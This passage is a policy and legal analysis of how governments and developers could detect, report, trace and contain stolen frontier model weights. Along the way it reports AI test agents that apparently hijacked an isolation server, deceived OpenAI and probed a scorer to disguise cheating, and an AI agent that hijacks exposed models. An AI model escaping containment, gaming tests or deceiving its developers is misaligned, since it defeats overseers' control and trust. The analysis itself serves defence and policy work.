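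The two state laws keep reports confidential but send them to offices that can't do much in the first hours. Neither California's emergency services office nor New York's financial regulator is equipped to trace stolen files through foreign servers. They may pass reports to federal agencies but don't have to. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without most of the benefit.

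Both states also require little detail in the report. They ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Neither asks for the network address that received the data, which an investigator hoping to freeze a server would want to know first.

### A theft that has hurt nobody

The state laws mention weight theft by name, but a developer must report it only if access to the weights or their removal "results in death or bodily injury". That will almost never have happened on the day of a theft.

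The other three kinds of critical safety incident don't fill the gap. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. Property includes intangible property, but the theft of the weights probably wouldn't qualify, even if they were worth more than a billion dollars. The loss has to arise from the model doing something, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control, and a person copying a file is neither of these. New York also excludes any fall in the value of the company's shares.

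Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The remaining kind of incident requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This might cover a model that copied its weights to an outside server, but it does not cover an ordinary theft. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it would even cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was arguably not designed to elicit that deception. But damage was limited and nobody was hurt, so it is hard to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

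On a literal reading, the 24-hour rule does not cover a dangerous theft that has not yet hurt anyone. It applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a theft is not a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt. Even then, the rule would apply only if more people were at imminent risk. A court might read the provision more broadly, but a company that has just discovered a theft is unlikely to wait for a ruling before deciding what to do.

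A duty to report a theft could arise indirectly, through a developer's safety framework. Both states require large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the framework has to describe how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft would presumably have to keep the promise, but developers write their own frameworks and can leave that promise out.

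Elsewhere, a developer's duty to report a theft depends on who the developer is. A signatory of the EU code would have to report it within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The EU's AI Act, which also binds developers that haven't signed the code, requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it defines those incidents by the harm they cause. A listed company would have to disclose a theft that mattered to its investors, and the theft of its best model surely would. A privately held American developer that has not signed the code and is not covered by CIRCIA would probably have no legal duty to tell any government that a frontier model's weights had been stolen, unless a contract required it to.

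Arnold and Llerena would change this by making model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. They argue that if a law requires reports only of mass casualties or enormous damage, the government learns nothing it wouldn't have learned anyway. For weight theft, the harm condition also delays the report until containment is impossible, because people get hurt after the thief has the weights running, and by then the relay server is long out of use.

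### Notice within 24 hours

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing a frontier system, the developer write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk, for example of helping with a large cyberattack. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment if appropriate. Later the agency could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega modelled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens.

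A theft would often qualify even if it had hurt nobody. If a developer's case depended on the model refusing dangerous requests, or on the company watching for misuse, the theft would undermine it at once. But Ortega's proposal covers only systems already open to the public. He notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too. Without that extension, the rule would not cover the theft of an unreleased model, which may be the most valuable thing a developer has.

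With this extension, the proposal might have made a difference in July 2026. On July 5, OpenAI learned that somebody had taken over a server that was supposed to help keep its test agents isolated. That finding would have weakened almost any argument that the tests were safe, and notice within 24 hours would have reached the government about five days before the intrusion began. An official might have read it and done nothing, but somebody outside the company might also have asked, before testing resumed, who had created the administrator account. OpenAI needed no deadline on July 20, because it told Hugging Face the same day.

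People who run incident responses reasonably object to such short deadlines because early reports are often wrong and writing them takes time from the people trying to stop the intruder. The July case supports the first objection. In its initial statement, OpenAI described one of the models as a "pre-release model", but a week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype never meant for release. OpenAI also initially said that the models were after the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could disguise their cheating.

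These were errors about what the model was and why it acted. They would matter a great deal to anyone assigning blame, but Hugging Face didn't need to know either to cancel a stolen password. Containment depends on fewer facts, and a company may have them within hours.

Arnold and Llerena answer the objection about distraction by splitting the report. Where a full account would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice that an incident has occurred, with details to follow once the company has dealt with it or when officials ask. They expect only a small subset of severe incidents to need a rapid response from law enforcement, and would allow more relaxed timelines for many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. A weight theft in progress seems clearly urgent. A short phone call could cover which model is involved, when the data started to leave,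 which outside addresses received it, and whom to call back. Both state laws already let a developer amend its report later, but they also require the developer to explain at the outset why the event meets the legal definition. That explanation is a job for lawyers and could delay the call.

False alarms are a more serious problem. By the earlier test, a mistaken private notice does little harm, so a company can send one while it is still quite unsure. But an agency that received a notice for every alert at every developer would soon stop reading them closely, and OpenAI's own staff dismissed the alert of June 27. New York's standard of reasonable belief is a sensible compromise, and it would work well for weight theft if the law no longer required that somebody be hurt first.

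A shorter reporting deadline helps more when the company detects the theft quickly. Suppose the company uses all the time the law allows, and the deadline is cut from 72 hours to 24. If detection takes nine days, the government learns of the theft after ten days instead of twelve, and the relay server is probably empty in both cases. If detection takes two hours, the government learns after 26 hours instead of 74. At 26 hours, a two-terabyte transfer that began with the theft and ran at 100 megabits per second would still have about 18 hours left. A good company would immediately cut the connection and call somebody who could find out where the first part of the file had gone.

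## Tracing the copy and freezing the servers it passes through

Investigators follow a stolen copy from the internet address that received it, and each step depends on records that a different company holds.

### From the developer's records to the next server

Investigators would start with the developer's own traffic records. A firewall or router typically logs which internal machine made each connection, which outside address it reached, when it started and ended, and how many bytes went out. These logs don't show what the files were, but if investigators sort them by volume, a transfer of a terabyte should be near the top. If the developer rents its machines, its cloud provider may hold some of the logs.

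Finding the company behind the outside address takes minutes, because public registries list who holds each block of addresses. It's often a hosting company that rents out virtual servers, and only that company knows which customer had the address at the time. Addresses pass from one customer to another, so investigators also have to supply a time. The *Law Enforcement Guidelines* of DigitalOcean, a large American host, require both the address and a date range.

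The host may know little about its customer. DigitalOcean, for example, has an email address, the IP address the customer used to set up the server, and a PayPal or Stripe reference for the payment. It has a name and phone number only if the customer chose to give them, and it doesn't verify what customers enter. These records may eventually help identify the thief, but to contain the copy, investigators need to know what is on the server and where it has been sending data.

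A server's contents and its connection logs can both disappear quickly. DigitalOcean generally purges a server's contents as soon as the customer deletes it, so a thief can move the weights and delete the server, leaving nothing for investigators with a warrant to find. The company also says it can't provide connection logs, and the thief could have edited any logs kept on the server itself. A US court can order a pen register, which collects addresses and times but no contents, according to DigitalOcean's *Transparency Report*. A pen register works only from the moment somebody switches it on, so it can't show what left the server before then.

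Companies with no connection to the thief may have a record of the onward transfer. Network operators keep summaries of the traffic they carry, and firms such as Team Cymru collect these summaries and sell access to them. Their coverage has gaps, and an intelligence agency may be able to fill some of them, especially abroad. If any of these sources yields a second address, the investigators go back to the registries and start again with the new host.

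Private companies can do much of this without the state. A government can add legal compulsion, secret intelligence and a contact at the hosting company who will answer in the middle of the night. It may also have reports from several victims who don't know about each other, and these may all point to the same server.

### The Colonial Pipeline data theft

The best-documented example of a trace and a freeze comes from a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies an estimated 45 per cent of the US East Coast's refined fuel. *Prepared Statement*, the testimony to Congress by Carmakal (2021), reports that on April 29, 2021, an intruder used an employee's password to log in to Colonial's network through an old remote-access profile that did not require a second code. Carmakal's company, Mandiant, investigated the attack for Colonial. The intruder was working with DarkSide, a criminal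 group that supplied ransomware to others for a share of the proceeds.

The thieves took data before they locked any computers. Dragos' *Lessons Learned from Telemetry Analysis of DarkSide Affiliate Exfiltration Operations*, by a company that specialises in industrial cybersecurity, reconstructs the transfer from Team Cymru's traffic summaries. Between 10:31 and 12:22 UTC on May 6, some 95 to 120 gigabytes went from Colonial's network to a rented virtual server. That is 111 minutes, or 6,660 seconds, so the rate was between

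$$\frac{8 \times 95 \times 10^9}{6{,}660} \approx 114 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{8 \times 120 \times 10^9}{6{,}660} \approx 144 \ \text{megabits per second}$$

At that speed, two terabytes of model weights would take between 31 and 39 hours.

Colonial discovered the attack early on May 7 and called in Mandiant the same morning. Robertson and Turton (2021), in *Cyber sleuths blunted the pipeline hack*, reported for Bloomberg that on May 8 a group of companies, including operators of US-based servers, shut off key machines the hackers were using. The White House, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency were involved. The hackers had been storing stolen data on these servers before relaying it to computers in Russia. They hadn't yet sent Colonial's data on, and investigators retrieved it. Robertson and Turton relied on anonymous sources and don't say whether the servers included the one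 Dragos traced, although it fits their description.

They also don't give the hour of the shut-off. If May 8 is the East Coast date, the shut-off came between 40 and 64 hours after the upload ended. The freeze succeeded because the thieves hadn't yet sent the data on, which would have taken less than two hours at the same speed as the upload.

Another victim was Smile Brands, which provides business services to dentists. Dragos found that 400 to 600 gigabytes from the company finished arriving at the same server at 09:51 UTC on April 24. Data purporting to be the company's appeared on DarkSide's leak site the same day. A response as fast as Colonial's would have come at least a day too late.

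The server had been receiving stolen files since April 23, thirteen days before Colonial's files arrived. If anyone had traced the Smile Brands transfer and gotten the server shut down, the thieves could have rented another, but investigators would at least have known who they were chasing.

Colonial's case is good evidence that a freeze can recover data that a thief hasn't moved yet, but it doesn't establish that Colonial's data was contained. The intruders had been in the network for a week before the transfer that Dragos saw, and Dragos acknowledges blind spots in the traffic data. None of Colonial's files were available on the leak site when Dragos did its analysis, which is what one would expect if the freeze had caught the only copy. But Colonial also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, which would also explain the files' absence, since Carmakal says thieves in such schemes usually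 demand money for a promise not to publish as well as for unlocking the computers.

The intruders may also have been watching the response. Dragos saw connections from Colonial's network to Tor, a system that hides who is communicating with whom, until 17:43 UTC on May 8. These could have come from ransom negotiations or from the intruders' own access. A thief who can read the security team's messages will know that a freeze is coming, so the developer should arrange it from phones and computers outside the affected network.

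A few days later DarkSide told its partners that its servers had been seized and that it was closing (Krebs on Security, 2021). This may be true, but some partners complained that DarkSide hadn't paid them, so it also had a motive to invent a seizure.

### Legal routes and how long they take

The quickest way to stop a relay server is to ask the company hosting it. Storing stolen data normally breaches a host's terms of service, so the host can suspend the customer without court approval.

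Inspecting a server's files is legally harder than disconnecting it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that the 1986 Act forbids cloud providers to knowingly divulge stored communications to anyone, with certain exceptions. To compel disclosure of contents, the government generally needs a warrant based on probable cause, though a court order or subpoena is often enough for account records. The Act doesn't restrict disconnection, so a host can cut a server off within minutes to keep the weights from leaving it, then wait for a warrant before showing anyone the files.

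But a careless request to a hosting provider could alert the thief. DigitalOcean says it may contact the customer when an inquiry alerts it to a breach of its terms. It also sends customers a copy of any legal demand unless a law or court order forbids it, and in most cases gives them seven days to object. A thief who receives such a notice will move the weights at once. Investigators should therefore first ask the provider to suspend the account without telling the customer, and obtain a non-disclosure order with the warrant.

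The American entries below follow DigitalOcean's rules, and the European ones come from Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) and the European Commission's *E-evidence*.

| Route | What investigators get | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary suspension | A disconnected server | Minutes, once the host agrees | The host may refuse or alert the customer |
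| Emergency disclosure | Customer information without a court order | Up to the host | Needs a danger of death or serious physical injury |
| US search warrant | Contents of the server | At least two weeks by the host's standard guidance | Needs probable cause |
| EU production order | Data from a provider in another member state | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | The emergency must threaten somebody's life or safety |
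| European Investigation Order | Evidence from another member state | Up to 120 days | Goes through the other state's authorities |
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence from a foreign state | 10 months on average | Goes through the other state's authorities |

Emergency disclosure procedures are poorly suited to weight theft. DigitalOcean requires an identifiable victim whom disclosure would protect from death or serious physical harm. There is usually no such victim on the day of the theft, even if the model could later help someone build a weapon. Most thefts fall outside the state reporting laws for the same reason.

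DigitalOcean generally asks for two weeks to respond, though the FBI would surely press for a faster answer in a case like this. A federal judge can approve a warrant over the telephone, so approval needn't take long. The delay is more likely to come from the host, particularly a small one. GlowHost, for example, promises in its *Legal Information Request Policy* to answer most requests within 30 days, although it gives priority to police and emergencies.

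The EU's production orders have been available since August 18, 2026. They cover cloud services that operate in the EU, wherever the data is stored, and a provider that ignores them risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) warned that day of significant gaps in how the Netherlands and many other member states had implemented the rules. Even where the rules are fully implemented, a production order only obtains evidence and doesn't shut down the server. A separate preservation order stops the provider from deleting or altering data, but the thief can still copy it.

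When a server is in another country, police do better to ask for a voluntary suspension than to begin with a formal request. DigitalOcean tells foreign authorities seeking information to go through an American court, a legal assistance treaty or a special agreement between governments, such as the one the UK has with the US. If British investigators found stolen weights on a server in New York, they could call the FBI and have it ask the host to disconnect the machine, then send the paperwork afterwards. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keep a contact point on duty around the clock for urgent requests. China and Russia haven't joined, and some hosts elsewhere attract customers by ignoring complaints.

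### Reaching into somebody else's computer

Sometimes the relay server is one that a hacker has hijacked from an innocent company, and nobody at the company can be reached. American courts can let the FBI act on such a server remotely. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. On April 13 the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had removed one group's web shells from hundreds of American computers. The FBI copied each web shell, then sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell. It tried to notify the owners afterwards.

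The operation didn't repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware, so a hacker with another way in could have come straight back. If the FBI deleted stolen weights from a relay server that the thief still controlled, the thief could also return, so it would be safer to disconnect the server first.

It was also slow for a response to a weight theft. Microsoft had disclosed the attacks on March 2, six weeks earlier. During March the owners of thousands of computers removed web shells themselves, and the FBI dealt with those that remained. Giving owners that time made sense because the web shells would stay where they were, but weights on a relay server will probably be moved.

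The FBI applied for its warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the federal criminal rules, according to the affidavit that the Justice Department (2021) unsealed. This provision lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. A single hijacked server wouldn't qualify, but a judge in its district could issue an ordinary warrant for it. Another provision applies where the suspect has used technology to hide a computer's location.

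Federal authorities still carry out remote clean-ups of this kind. In November 2026 they said they had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized related domain names (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). For a weight theft, they would need a warrant application mostly written in advance.

### What the FBI can do with stolen money

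The FBI already runs a rapid freezing service for fraudulent bank transfers, described in its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and files a complaint online. If the case meets certain criteria, an FBI team sends the details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already gone to another account, the team can follow it to this "second hop" and ask that bank for a freeze too.

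In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents and froze 58 per cent of the money that thieves had tried to take ($679 million of $1.16 billion), according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The rate was 61 per cent for transfers within the US, and the totals imply about 52 per cent for transfers abroad. These rates cover only cases that the team took on, so the rate for all fraud is presumably lower.

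One of its cases shows the value of a known contact. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their attorneys. The buyers reported the fraud to their bank, and the real attorneys tried without success to reach the receiving bank. After the FBI team made its request, the receiving bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

A government could build something similar for stolen weights, with contacts at the large hosts and network operators and criteria they had agreed on beforehand. It could also borrow the banks' use of indemnities. A victim who wants a payment recalled asks for a letter of indemnity or a hold-harmless letter, which sets out who bears the cost if the recall turns out to be a mistake. A developer whose weights were stolen could likewise promise to cover a host's losses from a mistaken suspension. Frontier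 developers can easily afford that, and a small host would have one less reason to wait for its lawyers.

The 58 per cent figure doesn't apply to stolen weights, however. Money leaves one account when it moves to another, so freezing even part of it reduces what the thief can spend. Copying a file leaves the original where it was. Suppose a thief has put a full copy of the weights on each of three servers, and investigators have a 58 per cent chance of freezing each server in time, independently of the others. They will freeze 58 per cent of the copies on average, but they will freeze all three only about 20 per cent of the time. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the thief still has the whole model.

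Money also remains worth chasing for longer than files. The US recovered most of Colonial's ransom a month after the attack (Strohm and Sebenius, 2021, *U.S. recovered majority of ransom paid in Colonial Pipeline hack*). Once investigators found the virtual wallet and took the funds, the thieves no longer had them. If the thieves had sent Colonial's files to Russia on May 7, seizing a computer there in June would have shown very little about where else the files were.

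### Refusing to rent the thief computing power

A thief who has safely stored the weights may still have nothing to run them on. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory, so two terabytes need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. In practice that means four machines with eight chips apiece, which rent for $96 an hour if each chip rents for $3. If the thief compresses the weights from two bytes each to half a byte, they take up 500 gigabytes and fit on a single machine for $24 an hour, though the model performs somewhat worse.

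A cloud company wouldn't notice this order among its ordinary business. The developer could give the company digital fingerprints of the stolen files to search for, but changing a single weight changes a file's fingerprint, and customers can encrypt their storage. The trace offers better leads. If whoever rented the relay server uses the same email address, payment account or network address to rent chips, the cloud company can spot the match and suspend the account. A large upload from a known relay server to newly rented chips would also be a strong sign.

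These leads stop being useful when the thief opens new accounts, so investigators should pass them to cloud companies on the first day. Better identity checks would help, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. But a thief could still use a front company or rent from a provider in a country with no such rule.

The thief could also hijack other people's machines. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over poorly protected AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. The Fireworks intruders likewise ran a workload on machines that weren't theirs. Hijacked chips are poorly suited to running a steady service because the owner may notice and lock the thief out, but a few days of use could be enough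 for one serious cyberattack.

Refusal therefore works best against small groups that want to run a large model for a long time. It can slow down a criminal who has money and patience.

### Taking down published weights

If the thief publishes the weights, the developer can send takedown requests to the sites that host them. In the US these requests usually rely on copyright law, which shields a site from liability for its users' uploads if it removes infringing material promptly after a notice. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled, because a training program set the numbers, not a human author. Most large sites would probably remove stolen weights anyway, as their own terms allow. A user can contest a copyright notice but has to give a name and address, which few thieves would want to do.

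Takedowns are most useful in the first hours, while downloads are still incomplete, even when the file is shared by torrent. When somebody first shares a file this way, the network has only one complete copy, and downloaders can trade only the pieces that the original machine has already sent. If that machine uploads at 100 megabits per second, it needs 44 hours to send two terabytes once. Until then, nobody else can have the whole model from that source, and if investigators get the machine disconnected, downloaders can be left with an incomplete set of files. At one gigabit per second, investigators have less than four and a half hours.

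After the first complete download, takedowns deter only casual users. The thief can also publish the weights where no one responds to takedown notices, such as on a hidden Tor site, whose address no registrar controls and whose host may be unknown. DarkSide's leak site was available for months.

### A state with its own data centres

An intelligence service that steals weights for its own government doesn't have to rent storage or chips, and it has no reason to publish the weights. A request for legal assistance would go to the government that ordered the theft. So investigators can stop the copy only while it is passing through someone else's machines.

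The stolen copy may well pass through intermediate servers, because a large transfer from an AI company straight to a foreign government's network would look suspicious. State hackers use equipment within reach of American courts. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* describes foreign state-sponsored hackers who infected home and small-office routers and linked them into a network. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used against American critical infrastructure.

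Seizing a domain can cut hackers off from their tools, but it doesn't recover files that have already left. Hijacked routers are harder to deal with than a rented server because they can pass data along without storing it, so there may be no copy on them to freeze, and there is no hosting company to call. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would need more than nine days to forward two terabytes, but a hundred of them working together would need a little over two hours. Investigators would have to find a hundred households in that time. If they fail, the remaining way to reach the copy is a cyber operation against another state's network, which is a much more serious step than asking a host to suspend a customer.

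## Preserving evidence

Even if investigators fail to stop the copy, they need to find out how the thief got in, which files the thief took and where those files went. The relevant records disappear at very different speeds, and companies delete many of them automatically, so investigators need to save them quickly and can leave most of the analysis for later.

### How quickly records disappear

The classic advice on what to save first, from *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), is to follow the "order of volatility", starting with whatever will vanish soonest. The processor's registers and cache come first, followed by the computer's memory and its lists of running programs and network routes. Temporary files come next, then the disk, then logs on other machines. The physical layout of the network and archived backups come last.

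A computer loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, and running programs overwrite parts of it within minutes. Some evidence exists only in memory, such as the key to an encrypted disk or the address where a program is sending copied files.

Logs last longer, but most companies delete them on a schedule. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes 30 days as the standard retention period. The board was a panel of officials and outside experts that examined major incidents for the US government.

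| Evidence | What it can show | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a running machine | Open connections, encryption keys, the thief's programs | Until the machine restarts; parts of it only minutes |
| Disk of a rented server | Stolen files and the thief's tools | At DigitalOcean, until the customer deletes the server |
| Traffic and access logs | When data left and where it went | Often about 30 days; some hosts keep none |
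| Account and payment records | Who rented the server | Months or years, because companies need them for billing and tax |

Suppose a developer keeps its logs for 30 days. An intruder enters its network on day 0 and copies the weights on day 45, and the developer notices on day 54. If it saves the logs that day, they go back to day 24, so they cover the copying but not the break-in. If it waits until day 76, the record of the copying is also gone.

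### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The group could forge logins because it had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to certify that someone had logged in. Like model weights, a signing key can be copied while the owner's original stays in place.

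The State Department caught the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that logged every access to a mailbox, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual patterns. It contacted Microsoft on June 16. The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for Commerce after the breach but couldn't supply the earlier records, because it had never collected them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also lacked earlier records for British victims and couldn't check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

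Even the start date is uncertain. Microsoft put the first access at May 15, about a month before the State Department reported the intrusion, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier and been missed because the logs went back only 30 days.

Nobody has established how the group got the key, though Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, from a corrupt insider to a quantum computer. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said that a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a snapshot of memory, and that the group had probably taken it from there through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of this theft because of its retention policies. In March 2024 it added that it had never found a snapshot containing the key.

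The investigators did better with evidence that still existed. By June 21, five days after the State Department had called Microsoft, the government had used legal process to get an American company to hand over a copy of the disk from a server it rented to the group. The copy revealed another compromised department account.

The board recommended that cloud companies keep access logs for each signing key while it is in use and for at least two years after it expires. It recommended keeping access logs for ordinary customer data for at least six months. A developer could sensibly apply the longer rule to its weights, because a log of who opened a weight file is very small compared with the file.

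### What to save on the first day

The developer's easiest first step is to switch off automatic deletion of logs, staff messages and security-camera footage. The developer should then save the memory and disks of any machine the intruder accessed, along with records of logins, outgoing traffic and access to the weight files.

Brezinski and Killalea recommend copying a disk bit by bit and analysing a second copy, so that the first copy stays unchanged. They also recommend recording who handled the evidence and how far off each machine's clock was. If two companies' clocks differ by five minutes, a file may appear to have arrived at the relay server before it left the developer.

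A cloud provider may have records that the developer can't see, such as which administrator started a machine or what traffic passed beneath the developer's own software. It can also copy a virtual server's memory and disk from outside. This is useful because the intruder may have altered the programs on the server, and Brezinski and Killalea warn against trusting those programs.

The relay host should first save the server's memory and disk, before the customer can delete the server. It should then save any traffic records, followed by the customer's login addresses, payment details and messages to support staff.

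If an insider may be responsible, the company should keep their laptop, portable drives and phone. IT departments often wipe and reissue a departing employee's laptop, so someone has to tell them not to. It is best to leave a phone switched on, because it is harder to unlock after a restart, and to shield it from networks, because its owner may be able to erase it remotely. The company can take back its own equipment, but the police generally need consent or a warrant to search a personal phone.

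The developer also needs an exact copy of the version that the thief took. Developers keep training their models and may overwrite or delete old versions, so the model running a month later could be a different one. If nobody knows which version was stolen, the developer should save every version the thief could have reached. It should keep these copies offline, since they could be stolen too.

The company should then compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the contents. Two different files will practically never have the same hash. Hashing two terabytes takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The company can give the hashes to the authorities that day and keep the weights to itself. If it produces a file in court three years later, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

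### Shutting machines down or leaving them on

Security staff who find an intruder naturally want to shut down the affected machines, and in a weight theft they have a good reason. At one gigabit per second, spending ten minutes copying the machines' memory with the connection open would let another 75 gigabytes out, or nearly 4 per cent of a two-terabyte model. At ten gigabits per second, more than a third of the model would get out.

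Shutting down a compromised machine erases its memory, and the intruder may have altered the shutdown process to destroy other evidence. Brezinski and Killalea therefore advise collecting the evidence before shutting down. Usually the team can cut the network connection and leave the power on, which stops the transfer and preserves the memory. But some malware wipes its traces when it detects that it is offline. If the server is virtual, the host can pause it and save its state, which also stops the malware.

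A harder decision is whether to leave the intruder's access open to learn more. The NCSC faced this choice in 2023. Disabling the compromised systems would protect the victims, but leaving them running would let the NCSC study the intrusion and check that its fixes kept the group out.

While the intruder is still copying the weights, the developer should cut the connection, because preventing a complete copy is probably worth more than any evidence gained by watching. Once the transfer has finished, the case for watching the intruder for a few hours is stronger, since they may reveal a relay server or a second way in. But they may also take something else, such as a newer model.

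Cutting off access can also produce evidence. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, Storm-0558 kept trying to use it. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so every attempt had to come from the group, which helped Microsoft determine the extent of the intrusion.

### Preservation requests

American investigators can have a provider save its records before they have a warrant to read them. Section 2703(f) of the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires communications and cloud providers to preserve records and other evidence at a government agency's request. The request lasts 90 days, and renewing it adds another 90. USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, a slide from 2001, notes that the agency needs no court order and can ask for contents as well as account records, but only those that already exist. If the thief logs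 in again the next day, the agency has to make a new request to preserve the new records, and a host can't preserve connection logs it never kept.

To read the saved records, the agency needs a subpoena for a customer's name, payment details, session times and network address. It needs at least a court order supported by specific facts for most other account records, and a warrant for a server's contents.

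Acting early is easier to justify because officials learn nothing from the preserved records until the agency obtains them, and the provider can delete the copy if the suspicion was wrong. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objects that forcing a provider to copy someone's data already interferes with their privacy and property, and that it creates a store of private information in case the police return with a warrant. This is a serious objection to routine requests for whole accounts, since no judge checks them first. It's weaker when the request covers one suspected relay server for two weeks and the customer could erase everything that night. Investigators could meet much of the objection by naming the server and the dates, and by letting the provider delete the copy if they don't promptly apply for a warrant.

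The Budapest Convention extends the idea across borders. Its members must be able to order quick preservation at home and must generally do the same when another member asks, often through contact points staffed around the clock. The country that receives the request must keep the data for at least 60 days to give the requesting country time to file a formal request for it. If traffic records show that a provider in another country helped carry the data, the country holding the records must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider and the route. A member can refuse if it believes helping would harm its sovereignty or security.

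Investigators should file the formal request early, because mutual legal assistance takes ten months on average and two American 90-day preservation periods last only about six. Under the convention, a country that has received the request must keep the data until it rules on the request, so filing within the first 60 days removes most of the risk of losing the data.

### Trade secrets and the state

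A developer has good reasons to hesitate before handing over evidence. A saved image of a machine that was running the model may contain the decrypted weights. Logs can reveal how the company trains its models, and may include customers' conversations. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but that doesn't protect the evidence from hackers. The hacking group Storm-0558 got into the email of two federal departments. The company may also worry that a regulator will use the material against it.

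The government can't rely on a company to decide which evidence matters. Microsoft put off contacting CISA because it didn't yet know the cause of the intrusion and wanted more certainty before sharing data. It gave Commerce only part of the relevant logs, so the department couldn't fully assess the damage. In November 2023 it told the board that its published explanation of the theft was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it publicly until the following March. A company that has lost its weights would have similar reasons to protect its reputation, and the thief might work on its security team.

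The company can avoid much of this conflict by saving everything but handing over very little at first. On the first day, the government needs the outside addresses that received the data, the times and the hashes. The company can keep the rest until a court or an agreement settles who may see it. If investigators suspect someone senior, an independent forensic firm should hold the evidence rather than the company. This arrangement delays any analysis that needs the full logs, which is a real drawback if the thief may still be inside other companies.

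### How Hugging Face analysed its logs

Analysing the logs can also expose them to outsiders. After the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. It wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen passwords and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code.

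The company switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. It advises others to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. Oleg Afonin, who writes for a company that sells forensic software, argues that keeping the data in-house usually matters more in court than speed. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026) gives a fuller account.

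A frontier developer could use its own models to analyze the log, without the usual refusals. A small hosting company or a police force would have more trouble, and the police would benefit from keeping their own model for this work. Whoever does the analysis should first save and hash the original log, because AI models make mistakes and someone may need to check their conclusions.

### Recognising the stolen model later

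Months after the theft, a company may release a model that looks suspiciously similar to the stolen one. If investigators can get its weight files, matching hashes would prove that it is the stolen model. But a thief can change the hash with a little further training, so investigators also need model fingerprinting, a search for similarities that survive such changes.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate random weights. A model's internal units can be put in a different order without changing its answers, much as one can reorder the rows of a table. If two models have separate origins, the original order of the first should match the second no better than a random reordering does. The test compares the original with *T* reordered copies. If the original matches better than all of them, the probability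 of a result that extreme by chance is

$$p = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

With 999 reordered copies, that probability is one in a thousand. Zhu and colleagues also found a quicker calculation that can give much smaller probabilities. Among 210 pairs of models, they identified all 69 that shared an origin, including a pair in which one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that the model leaked from Mistral in January 2024 descended from Meta's Llama 2. Their method treats a distilled model as independent, so it can help distinguish weight theft from distillation.

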